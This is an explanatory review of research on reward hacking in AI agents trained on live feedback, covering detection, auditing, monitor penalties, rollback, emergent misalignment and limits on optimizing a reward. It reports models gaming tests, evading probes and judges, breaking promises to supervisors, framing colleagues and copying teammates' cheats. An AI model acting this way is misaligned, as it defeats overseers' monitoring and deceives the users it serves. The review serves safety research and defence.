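| An action suddenly becomes more or less common | The reward favors or penalizes it by mistake | Users' requests or the agent's tools changed | Run old and new versions on the same requests |
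| Attempts get shorter or emptier | Giving up scores better than failing | The model became more efficient | Count finished tasks per 100 requests |
| Gains come from one group of users | The model exploits that group's feedback | A new feature helps that group | Get independent ratings of that group's sessions |

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created a gap between reward and quality. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an AI judge's scores plus a bonus for a feature unrelated to quality, such as using certain words or praising its own answer. In six of eight runs, the score without the bonus eventually leveled off or fell while the total reward kept rising. A model rewarded for praising itself scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, down from 42.8 before training, while a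 model trained without the bonus scored 47.4.

Hacking began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin earlier when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. Developers can therefore search early records for superficial features that correlate with success and watch those most closely.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports a similar gap on two reasoning tasks, where training accuracy rose sharply but test accuracy did not. It also warns that plausible written reasoning can conceal the shortcut.

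A change in how often the model does something is easier to measure than a change in quality. Cursor discovered from a falling rate of edits that its agent was asking needless clarifying questions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase did not look alarming at the time, but a later analysis found that 66.7% of the mentions came from users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, although that setting produced only 2.5% of responses. The word was roughly 80 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others.

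OpenAI used that concentration to trace the habit to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy setting.

Nobody would have listed goblins as a symptom in advance. In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues call chasing individual artifacts such as length or formatting unsustainable, so developers should also compare versions without deciding beforehand what to look for.

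A model may show warning signs before any hacking is visible. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) measured a model's ability to judge whether an answer is correct, predict whether the reward will accept it, and reason about cases where correctness and reward differ. This ability developed before sustained hacking, and its level predicted when hacking would start and how severe it would be. Measuring this ability requires tasks for which developers know the right answer, so the method works better on a fixed test set than on live requests.

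### How many sessions to audit

If a hack occurs in a fraction f of sessions, the chance that a random sample of n sessions contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For f = 1%, this reaches 95% at n = 299. As a rule of thumb, the sample needs about 3/f sessions, which is 300 for a hack that occurs in 1% of sessions and 3,000 for one that occurs in 0.1%. If we find no hack in 300 sessions, it probably occurs in less than 1% of all sessions, but it may still be present.

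The formula assumes that the auditor recognizes every hack. If the auditor misses 40% of them, the sample has to grow from 300 to about 500. Measuring a change in the hack rate takes a much larger sample than finding one hack. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 2,300 sessions from each version.

If a new version is released every five hours and each session takes five minutes to audit, auditing 300 sessions per release would take about 22 full-time employees. Auditing 300 sessions a day would take about five, but the sample would then mix several versions, and a new hack would show up in only some of those versions.

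Sampling by group helps when a hack is concentrated, but it is hard to know which groups to sample. Suppose a hack affects half the sessions in a group that makes up 2% of traffic, so it occurs in 1% of sessions overall. A random audit needs about 300 sessions for a 95% chance of including a case, while five sessions from that group have a 97% chance.

Some hacks are too rare for people to find by reading conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that GPT-5.4 did what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking" in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns. At that rate, a person would have to read about 8,500 turns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI used another language model to grade the conversations, which makes samples of this size practical but adds the grader's own errors.

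### AI detectors work better when they compare

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian measured those errors in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (January 2026). Their benchmark has 517 records of coding sessions, of which 249 are honest and the rest contain hacks from 54 categories. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions, and three software engineers checked them.

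The best detector, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare sessions in a group. F1 accounts for both missed hacks and false alarms, so 63% is not the share of hacks caught. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single sessions but missed most of the hacks. Models were much better at identifying altered tests than misused tools or leaked information. Newer models may do better.

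Detectors often classified hacks as legitimate because the user had accepted the result. This mistake is especially serious in a loop that learns from users, because the hacks that users accept are the ones that live training rewards. Developers could hide the user's reaction from the detector, but that would also hide useful complaints.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also found that comparison helped. They built an agent that searches training logs for differences between early and late outputs. The agent had no access to the hidden bonus, but it found all six cases of hacking and estimated when the hacking began to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that judged outputs step by step missed three of the six, and the proxy scores didn't help them.

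False alarms matter more in live traffic, where most sessions are honest. Suppose 1% of 10,000 sessions contain a hack, and a detector catches 60% of the hacks but also flags 5% of honest sessions. It flags 60 hacks and 495 honest sessions. Reviewers will still find hacks faster by reading flagged sessions than random ones, but they need the random sample to find the hacks the detector misses.

### Penalizing what a monitor flags

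Developers can use a detector to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it flags something. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks, with ten runs of each setup. In the main task, the model wrote code and could pass by defining its own version of the test function. In another, it could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and in the third, it could pad a biography with invented facts.

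One kind of monitor was a large language model that read the answer. The other was a probe, a small classifier that read the internal activations of the model being trained. With a simple penalty from either monitor, most coding runs still ended in hacking.

The rewards explain how this happens. A coding answer earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for compiling, and a flag cost 3. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns

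0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns about 1.25, allowing for false alarms on 10% of attempts. Honesty therefore pays. But if the model finds a style of hacking that the monitor catches only half the time, a hack earns 2.

A monitor that affects the reward is part of the proxy reward, so training can overoptimize it. When the monitor was the language-model judge, the share of hacks followed by an explanation of the code rose from 5% to 29%, and these explanations made the judge slightly less accurate. When the monitor was the probe, the model first exploited the probe's existing errors and later changed its own internal activations. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy and random errors worked as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training, because random errors have no pattern for the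 model to learn.

Several changes helped, though most had a cost:

| Change | Result in the coding task |
|---|---|
| More capable judge | The model solved 19.4% of problems after training, compared with 12.7% for a judge with similar accuracy beforehand |
| Flagging more answers | Less hacking, but more false alarms |
| Heavier penalty | Less hacking, but 40% of runs with the heaviest graded penalty collapsed into useless answers |
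| Dropping answers flagged by the probe | The model no longer changed its activations to evade the probe, but some runs still hacked |
| Easier problems | 60% of unmonitored runs hacked instead of 100%, and hacking started about 70 steps later |

In the medical task, combinations of these changes reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, an improved judge cut the hacking rate by 86 percentage points, but an improved probe cut it by only 9. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without reducing performance.

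False alarms also did damage. In one run, the probe initially flagged about 60% of answers although none was a hack. The model never learned to hack, but its activations shifted until the probe stopped flagging its answers. Afterwards, the probe caught only 48% of known hacks, down from 89%. In other runs, the model found worthless answers that the monitor didn't flag, such as a program that printed "Hello, world!". These scored better than penalized wrong answers, so training made them more common.

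This is a strong reason to keep at least one monitor out of training. If every monitor contributes to the reward, developers can't tell whether a falling number of flags means less hacking or better evasion. The monitor kept out of training should also work differently from the others. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other language-model judges fell by 30% to 34%, although the model had never trained against them. A comparison of files or an audit by people is less likely to share the judges' weaknesses.

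### Does more training always mean more hacking?

Wong and colleagues also extended their coding runs on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps, and the hacking rate hardly changed in any run. Two of the eight runs by Wang, Hao and colleagues never developed hacking. More training therefore doesn't always produce more hacking. If honest attempts succeed often enough, hacking can level off or fail to take over.

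The result is weaker evidence about training that continues indefinitely. In the runs where hacking had already taken over, it had little room to grow. About four of the ten unmonitored runs were clean at step 400. Even if hacking had a 50% chance of emerging in each of them over the next 400 steps, all four would stay clean one time in 16. The training also used a KL penalty and a learning rate that fell over time, which both make a plateau more likely.

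The problems and the loophole also stayed the same throughout. But in a live loop, a new tool or a change in users' requests can create a loophole that wasn't there during the plateau. Developers can't treat a stable hacking rate as permanent, but they don't need to assume that every additional update makes it worse.

### Forecasting when hacking will start

In *SimHack* (October 2026), Deng, Bie and Ponomareva tried to predict, before training begins, when a model will start hacking. They reported on 325 training runs using 33 recipes that varied in model size, order of problems, learning rate and other settings. They define the start of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks.

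For each problem, SimHack tracks the probabilities that an attempt is correct, a hack, or something else, without simulating the model's weights. It draws simulated attempts, then updates the probabilities according to how attempts on one problem affected behavior on others in earlier runs. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible starting points.

After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, SimHack predicted the median step at which hacking began for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates based on five real runs of each recipe. Both methods had zero error on one recipe, probably because hacking never became dominant and the starting step defaulted to the last one. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is about 12.9%.

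Hacking started sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem, which gives it more chances to discover a rare hack. It also started sooner when training began with the easiest problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for later, when few honest successes compete with the hacks, which would fit the finding that easier problems reduce hacking overall. A high initial rate of hacking did not necessarily mean an early start. Problem orderings chosen with SimHack's help delayed the start by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings.

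These forecasts probably wouldn't carry over directly to live data. SimHack needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems and a reliable label for every hack, and it estimates the model's initial behavior from hundreds of attempts at each problem. A live agent keeps getting new requests, usually has one attempt at each, and may find a hack that nobody has labeled.

A company could still use the method on a fixed set of recorded tasks with known loopholes to compare training settings before using them live. The method's ranking of settings may carry over to live use better than the dates it predicts, but nobody has tested this. The effect of extra attempts is also a concern for large services, where even very rare hacks turn up regularly.

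### Pausing, restoring and resuming

When an audit confirms a hack, the company should first pause updates so no further version learns from the faulty reward. It should keep collecting records, because engineers will need them to find the cause. Pausing leaves the hacked version in service, so the company should then restore an earlier checkpoint.

That checkpoint must predate the hack, which may have begun long before anyone noticed it. Engineers can find the checkpoint by running old versions on the same requests and halving the range of candidates each time. If the hack has become steadily more common, this takes about eight comparisons for 200 versions, which is six weeks of releases at one every five hours. Each comparison needs enough requests to reveal a rare hack, as in an audit.

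It's worth restoring weights from somewhat before the first visible case of reward hacking. Beigi and colleagues found that the model kept its ability to exploit the reward when a correct reward suppressed open hacking, so fixing the reward and continuing from the latest weights could leave that ability in place.

The company also has to restore the agent's stored memory, the reward model and the reference policy. If the reference policy comes from a hacked version, the KL penalty will pull the restored model back toward the hack.

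The next step is to remove the tainted data, most simply by excluding every record the affected versions produced, including those used to refresh the reward model. Searching only for the symptom is risky. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data for goblins, it found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become habitual too, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to filter every successful hack out of training, yet hacking still took over in four of ten runs. The model learned to rewrite tests from two kinds of answers that the filter left in: those that rewrote the test but failed anyway, and those that rewrote it and also solved the problem.

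The company can then correct the reward. To find the fault, OpenAI compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't, and checked which reward signal scored the goblin and gremlin outputs higher. The Nerdy reward did so in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI removed that signal and filtered the training data. After correcting a reward, a company should also rescore its stored records, since the old scores contain the same fault.

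Re-testing should cover both the restored model and the corrected reward. To test the model, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent real conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. For types of misbehavior whose frequency changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, so a clean result is least convincing for hacks that involve tools.

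After testing the restored model, the company needs to do a short training run away from users and audit the result, because the first test can't show whether training on the new reward will bring the hack back. If the test and the audit both go well, the company can resume live training with a small share of users. Audits should stay more frequent than usual for at least as long as the hack originally took to appear.

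### What a rollback cannot restore

Rolling back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, changes only what the model does next. It doesn't fix faulty code already in customers' projects, recall emails, reverse payments or recover deleted files. Someone who quit a job on the agent's advice may not get it back. To repair any of this, the company needs a record of which version handled each session, so it can tell the affected users and check their work.

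Users may keep habits they formed with the hacked version, such as accepting edits without reading them. Their feedback then remains a poor guide after the model is fixed. When the company restores an earlier checkpoint, it also loses anything useful the agent learned after that point, unless it can retrain on clean records.

Other models may have inherited the hack. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, and it ended up with the same habit. OpenAI added an instruction to the coding agent's prompt to suppress the habit.

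## Checking what rewarded hacks have taught the model

OpenAI rewarded a nerdy style in only one setting, but the word "goblin" also became more common outside that setting. Overusing a word is harmless, but cheating might spread in the same way. A training loop that runs for months can reward thousands of hacks before anyone notices. The company running it then needs to know whether the model has learned one bad habit or something broader.

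### From cheating on tests to other misbehavior

The best-known evidence of a broader effect comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced the setup at the UK AI Security Institute and describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The Anthropic researchers first taught a model some ways to cheat on programming tests, either by describing the hacks in its prompt or by training it on invented articles about them. They then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the hacks worked. One hack ended the program with a success code before any test ran, and another made every comparison of answers come out equal. Models that discovered the hacks went on to misbehave in unrelated evaluations, an effect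 researchers call emergent misalignment.

Golechha and colleagues repeated this with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them, all four still learned to hack under most training settings. The wider misbehavior was much less consistent. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of attempts at one test, but misbehaved in 2.5% to 5.5% of attempts at three others. A baseline model trained the same way, but with the loopholes closed, also drifted toward misbehavior, so the hacks may not explain all of it. In one setup, the largest model misbehaved less after training than before.

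Some of the effect may also come from the invented articles. Two of the four models became more misaligned after being trained on them, before any reinforcement learning, although the Anthropic researchers had not seen this in their own model.

A 32-billion-parameter model trained with a KL penalty still learned to hack. Compared with a version trained without the penalty, it more often appeared in its reasoning to be solving the problem honestly, and it showed less misalignment elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues suspect that it had memorized the hack instead of reasoning about it. The penalty may therefore have limited the hack's effect on the model's other behavior while making the hack harder to detect from the model's reasoning.

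One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the hack as acceptable, so using it no longer breaks a rule. The Anthropic researchers used it, as did Khalifa and colleagues, who told a model to cheat during training and later removed the instruction. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe it as a partial remedy that can still leave undesirable behavior. Putting the same message in training documents doesn't seem to work. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that framed reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, but the model still became misaligned when it later learned to hack.

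Inoculation prompting is awkward to use when agents learn from live work, because they train on the same prompt they use with customers. A company can hardly tell an agent working in a customer's codebase that cheating is fine. It could add that statement only when computing the update, but the agent would then have chosen its actions under a different prompt from the one used in training.

### Does training make a model seek reward?

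If a hack does spread, it may be because the model has learned to pursue reward itself. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that such training does not normally produce models that do this. Under the update formula from Lambert's textbook, a coding agent that earns a high reward for deleting a failing test becomes more likely to delete failing tests. The formula does not require the agent to have a concept of reward or to want it.

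Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably take reward without finishing the task rather than finish the task without reward. If it were rewarded for eating pizza, it would take the reward and leave the pizza. Many hacks don't require a reward optimizer, since an agent can write a test's expected answer into a program out of habit. Turner's argument applies to policy-gradient methods, which most of the loops described so far use, but not to the idealized planner in the theoretical case for tampering.

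Others disagree about how broadly this applies. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a forum, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that the rival predictions share the premise that training favors any motivation whose behavior scores well. An agent that wants to help and an agent that wants a high score can therefore earn the same reward. To tell them apart, developers need a situation where they would act differently.

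Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, created such situations by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents stating that its grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. If each copy writes in the style it was told its grader prefers, the model is sensitive to what it thinks earns reward. The documents need to state both preferences, because a helpful model that read only about the grader's might assume that users shared it.

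They applied this to four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, all taken before any safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints more often followed the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. The checkpoints' choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

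In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a task that it could complete only by using it:

| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), make changes near 0% or 100% comparable with changes near 50%. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so most of the effect came from the belief that honesty was rewarded.

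The result is strong evidence that this run made the model more sensitive to its grader. It doesn't refute Turner, because the model that broke its promise also finished the task. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly, to include any model that represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it predicts the grader will reward.

Hacking itself seems to increase this sensitivity. Switching the grader's preference changed the share of answers in the favored style by 33 percentage points on average in the open model gpt-oss-120b, and by 86 points in a version trained to hack. In another model, Kimi K2.5, training to hack raised the figure from 2 to 15 points. These increases are more informative than any single score, because the method may be biased toward finding that a model sides with the grader. Even a model deliberately trained to please users sided slightly with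 the grader on three of four evaluations.

### Why varied tasks might favor general strategies

A rewarded hack can also spread traits that merely accompany it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that such changes follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In a simple case where a fraction p of attempts have some trait, each update changes that fraction in proportion to

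p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

A trait can become more common without causing the extra reward. Suppose an agent thinks about how its work will be scored in 10% of its attempts, and that these earn 0.6 on average while the others earn 0.5. Multiplying the shares of attempts with and without the trait by the difference in reward gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, which is positive, so the trait becomes more common. This would happen even if those attempts earned more only because they were mostly on easy tasks. GRPO avoids this error by comparing attempts at the same task, which a live loop usually can't do.

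Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward, because narrower tricks get fewer attempts in which to develop. For example, if 100,000 attempts are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets 10,000 attempts, but if they are split among 10,000 kinds, it gets 10. A strategy that works on every kind gets all 100,000 in both cases.

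*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy model and lists conditions for it to hold. Thinking about reward must give an advantage on average, and skill at doing so must transfer between tasks at least as easily as ordinary skills do. The post describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a reward-seeking model at all. A commenter adds that arithmetic also transfers well, though it isn't a form of reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favor useful general skills too.

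A coding assistant that learns from thousands of companies' projects works on very varied tasks, but its reward channel stays much the same across them. Learning what that channel counts as success could therefore help the assistant on every task, while a trick that works on one customer's test suite would rarely be useful again. This is a reason to test live agents for reward-seeking. The o3 measurement, however, came from a run with automatic graders and a fixed end, and nobody has published the same measurement for a loop trained on users' reactions.

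The difference affects how the agent responds to a corrected reward. If the agent has only a habit, the correction should gradually weaken it wherever new records cover it. A reward-seeking agent may improve as soon as it learns of the new rule, but only where it expects the rule to apply. In a live loop, it might behave well in ordinary sessions, which could all be used for training, and badly in interactions it knows are excluded from training, such as the background requests in OpenClaw-RL.

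### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up a hack from each other without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to fit the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. In many experiments, agents could read a shared record of teammates' code, where software labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

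Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. The shared record made a large difference:

| Agents that saw a cheat | Share that cheated | Comparison group | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | Saw only honest work | 4% |
| Saw an accepted cheat, then got a new problem in the same conversation | 70% | Started with an empty record, then got a new problem | 32% |
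| Had a cheating neighbor in a network of 256 agents | 44% | Had no cheating neighbor | 2% |

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway. These agents could still see in the record a method that passed the faulty test. Copying of accepted cheats fell from 96% to 68% with an added note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Warnings from honest agents worked well only if they came before the cheat was labeled as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one.

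Most of these figures come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted, so cheating doesn't always spread. The effect also faded quickly in some conditions. Among fresh agents given only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% in the comparison group. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents that moved on to a second problem cheated on it.

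Vaid never updated the models' weights and leaves open whether an accepted cheat does lasting harm once it enters a shared memory or a training set. In a loop that pools experience, a cheat could spread through both. Suppose one agent in a team of 16 gets a cheat accepted, and the other 15 copy it at the 94% rate. The next batch of training data then contains about 14 more rewarded cheats. An update on that data would teach the cheat to agents that never saw the record, and starting a fresh conversation would no longer remove it.

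A company that pools experience should therefore label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, as Vaid recommends. When engineers find a cheat, they should trace which agents could read it and check those agents' sessions first. Deleting the cheat from the shared record seems safer than marking it as rejected, though Vaid did not test deletion.

### Tests to run after an incident

A company that restores an earlier checkpoint still needs to find out how far the hack's effects went, because that determines how old the checkpoint has to be. Engineers can start by comparing the hacked version with one from before the hack on the same tasks, but some differences may come from months of ordinary training between the two. A control helped Golechha and colleagues, and engineers can make one here by retraining the older version on the same records with the hacked ones removed, then checking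 which differences remain. This is practical only for a fairly recent hack, since training on old records can become unstable.

Engineers should first check the model on tasks unrelated to the hack. If it learned to rewrite tests, they can check whether it now also misreports its work, blames a colleague for its mistakes or interferes with monitoring. They should look at each result separately, because an average would have reduced the 65% rate of framing a colleague to 12.8%. They need about 280 attempts by each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 5% at the usual 5% significance level. They should score the model's actions rather than its written reasoning.

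Next, engineers can give the model tasks on which the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. The easiest way is to state the conflict in the prompt, for instance by saying that the user wants short functions but an automatic grader rewards long ones. Højmark and colleagues found that models can recognize this as a test. One model chose what the user wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice, so it was still seeking reward.

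Training two copies on opposing documents largely avoids the problem but costs more. Højmark and colleagues used about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens, for each copy. A company could run the test on one harmless style preference, using two copies of the hacked version and two of the older one. If the gap between the two copies is much larger for the hacked version, the training between the two versions has probably made the model more sensitive to its grader. The control can show whether the hacks were responsible.

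If agents share their work, engineers should repeat the tests after showing the agent a teammate's cheat that was accepted, because a model that seems to behave well alone may misbehave in a team.

If the older version does as badly as the hacked one, the hack the engineers found probably isn't the cause. They then have to test still earlier checkpoints, going back to the original release if necessary. If the original release also fails, no rollback within the loop will fix the problem.

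## Deciding whether an outcome reward may be optimized without a limit

A rollback can't undo everything an agent has learned or done because of a bad reward, so a company has to decide in advance how far training may optimize a reward. Some researchers think an agent that can observe real outcomes should never stop learning from them. Others have proved that, under certain assumptions, a capable enough agent with a fixed, outcome-based reward will cause a catastrophe unless that reward contains a huge amount of information.

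### The case for never stopping

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, criticize the usual practice of training a policy, freezing it at release and retraining it when performance drops. They give four reasons a frozen policy goes out of date. The agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when a ride-hailing service sends a driver across town and leaves fewer drivers nearby. Conditions also change for outside reasons, such as the seasons or wear on machine parts. The people in charge change their goals, and the agent keeps meeting situations that its training did not include. A program that has completely solved checkers can safely stop learning, but few deployed agents have completely solved their tasks.

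Their best evidence is from Lyft, which in 2021 began updating its system for matching drivers with riders from live results. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and revenue rose by over $30 million a year. Before the global launch, Lyft alternated between policies to measure the effect, so the gain probably came from the new system.

Behdin and colleagues reply to safety concerns by arguing that frozen policies aren't safe either, since they get worse or need people to step in. That is a good argument against freezing a policy forever, but a much weaker one against retraining it periodically and testing it fully each time. They accept periodic retraining as a form of continual learning but would prefer the agent to decide when to update, which would remove a natural point for human review.

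The paper limits its position to cases where the reward signal "can be trusted", and gives click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as examples of reliable feedback. Companies can measure all three accurately, but clickbait raises click-through rates, and an assistant can raise its acceptance rate by attempting only easy edits. The paper shows that an agent that keeps learning can earn more measured reward, but not whether the true reward also rises.

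### Does every hack become a bug report?

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor accept that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, but they think a model is less likely to get away with it. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

A successful hack raises the reward, so evidence of the hack has to come from something other than the reward. Cursor monitored how often its agent edited code, and that was how it discovered the agent was asking needless clarifying questions. The argument therefore depends on someone noticing the hack, and users often don't. Claude's users, for example, gave above-average ratings to conversations that had apparently left them with false beliefs.

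The damage also has to be reversible. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but a bug report doesn't recover money that was paid to a fraudster.

Finally, developers must correct the reward faster than training exploits it. Suppose an audit finds a hack in 1% of sessions, and engineers need two days to fix the reward. If the odds of the hack double every day, it will reach about 4% of sessions before the fix is ready. If they double with every five-hour release, it will reach 89%. Pausing training as soon as the audit finds the hack would avoid most of this growth.

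Correcting the reward in time will become harder as agents take on longer tasks, because users' feedback will arrive later and less often.

### The case against a fixed objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a designer, an agent and an environment. An outcome is everything that happens after release, such as the full record of a coding agent's requests, tests and logs. The designer has a true reward for every outcome but can't write it down exactly, so the designer gives the agent a proxy reward that depends only on the outcome. The agent knows how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest average proxy reward.

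They define catastrophe using two reference points. One is the best result from a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for instance, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the best result from a highly capable agent pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's wishes. It might rearrange the world to suit that goal, which is far worse. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

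Suppose an electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. This could cause a catastrophic blackout. The company could forbid this strategy, but Marklund and colleagues argue that it could never list all the others in advance.

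Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ v).

V is the safety threshold, and v is the value of pursuing an unrelated goal plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The last term, p, concerns the outcome that is easiest to reach. It is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about that outcome if it tried. When p is small, the designer needs a long list of safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

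This minimum depends heavily on the values assumed. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p at one in a billion, D is about 2.3 bits and the total is 2.3 billion bits. An acceptance or rejection carries at most one bit, so Cursor Tab's 400 million requests a day could in principle supply that much in six days. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes. If picking out one safe outcome takes a terabyte, and V and p stay the same, Tab would need about 27 billion years to supply enough bits. Nobody has measured how rare safe outcomes are, so the theorem alone doesn't establish that the required amount of feedback is impractical.

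The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. A second version allows groups of outcomes with equal value. This seems to help more than Marklund and colleagues claim. They say it hardly does, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But if "the grid keeps running normally" is one group, a capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in it. Then p is close to 1 and the minimum shrinks to D. A minimum that small removes the theorem's main reason to consider a fixed reward hopeless, though it doesn't make one safe.

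They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then some proxy combined with some limit on optimization does better than the harmless baseline, however little information the designer can supply. The limit is a KL penalty toward those policies. This agrees with the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, but the theorem doesn't show how to find the right limit or how large the gain will be.

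### What changes when people correct the reward

The proof requires the designer to specify the reward before the agent learns about the environment. Regular corrections break that assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent whose reward people keep revising. Corrections could also greatly reduce how much people have to judge, because people who watch the agent work need to judge only the outcomes that turn out to be possible, rather than the long list that the factor 1/p represents. Marklund and colleagues consider regular correction promising, but leave open when it would avert a catastrophe.

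The reward is still fixed between corrections, however, so each correction must arrive before the agent can do irreversible damage or gain influence over the next one. A correction every five hours may be enough for code suggestions, but an agent that can empty a bank account in seconds needs someone to check its actions beforehand. As with reward-model refreshes, corrections must also come more often if training changes the policy faster.

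*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a follow-up paper, changes both reference points. The first becomes the value if nobody deploys the agent, and the second becomes the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves things worse than if nobody had deployed it, but it has undone only a tiny part of what people have built.

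This definition doesn't assume a fixed reward, so it also applies to a live loop. Suppose a company would be worth 100 without the agent and 0 if its money were spent at random. An agent that leaves it worth 95 has undone 5% of that value, and one that leaves it worth 20 has undone 80%. The company can estimate what it would be worth without the agent by having people keep doing some comparable work.

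### Capped rewards and quantilizers

A cap on the reward is the easiest limit to add. It stops a few extreme results from dominating training, which matters most for heavy-tailed rewards such as revenue. But the theorem by Marklund and colleagues allows ties, so it covers capped rewards too. If a million outcomes all get the maximum reward, the agent has no reason to choose a good one. It may also take extreme measures to make sure it reaches the cap. An agent rewarded for cutting costs by up to 5% has no reason to cut them by 40%, but it might still delay every invoice in case it falls short of 5%.

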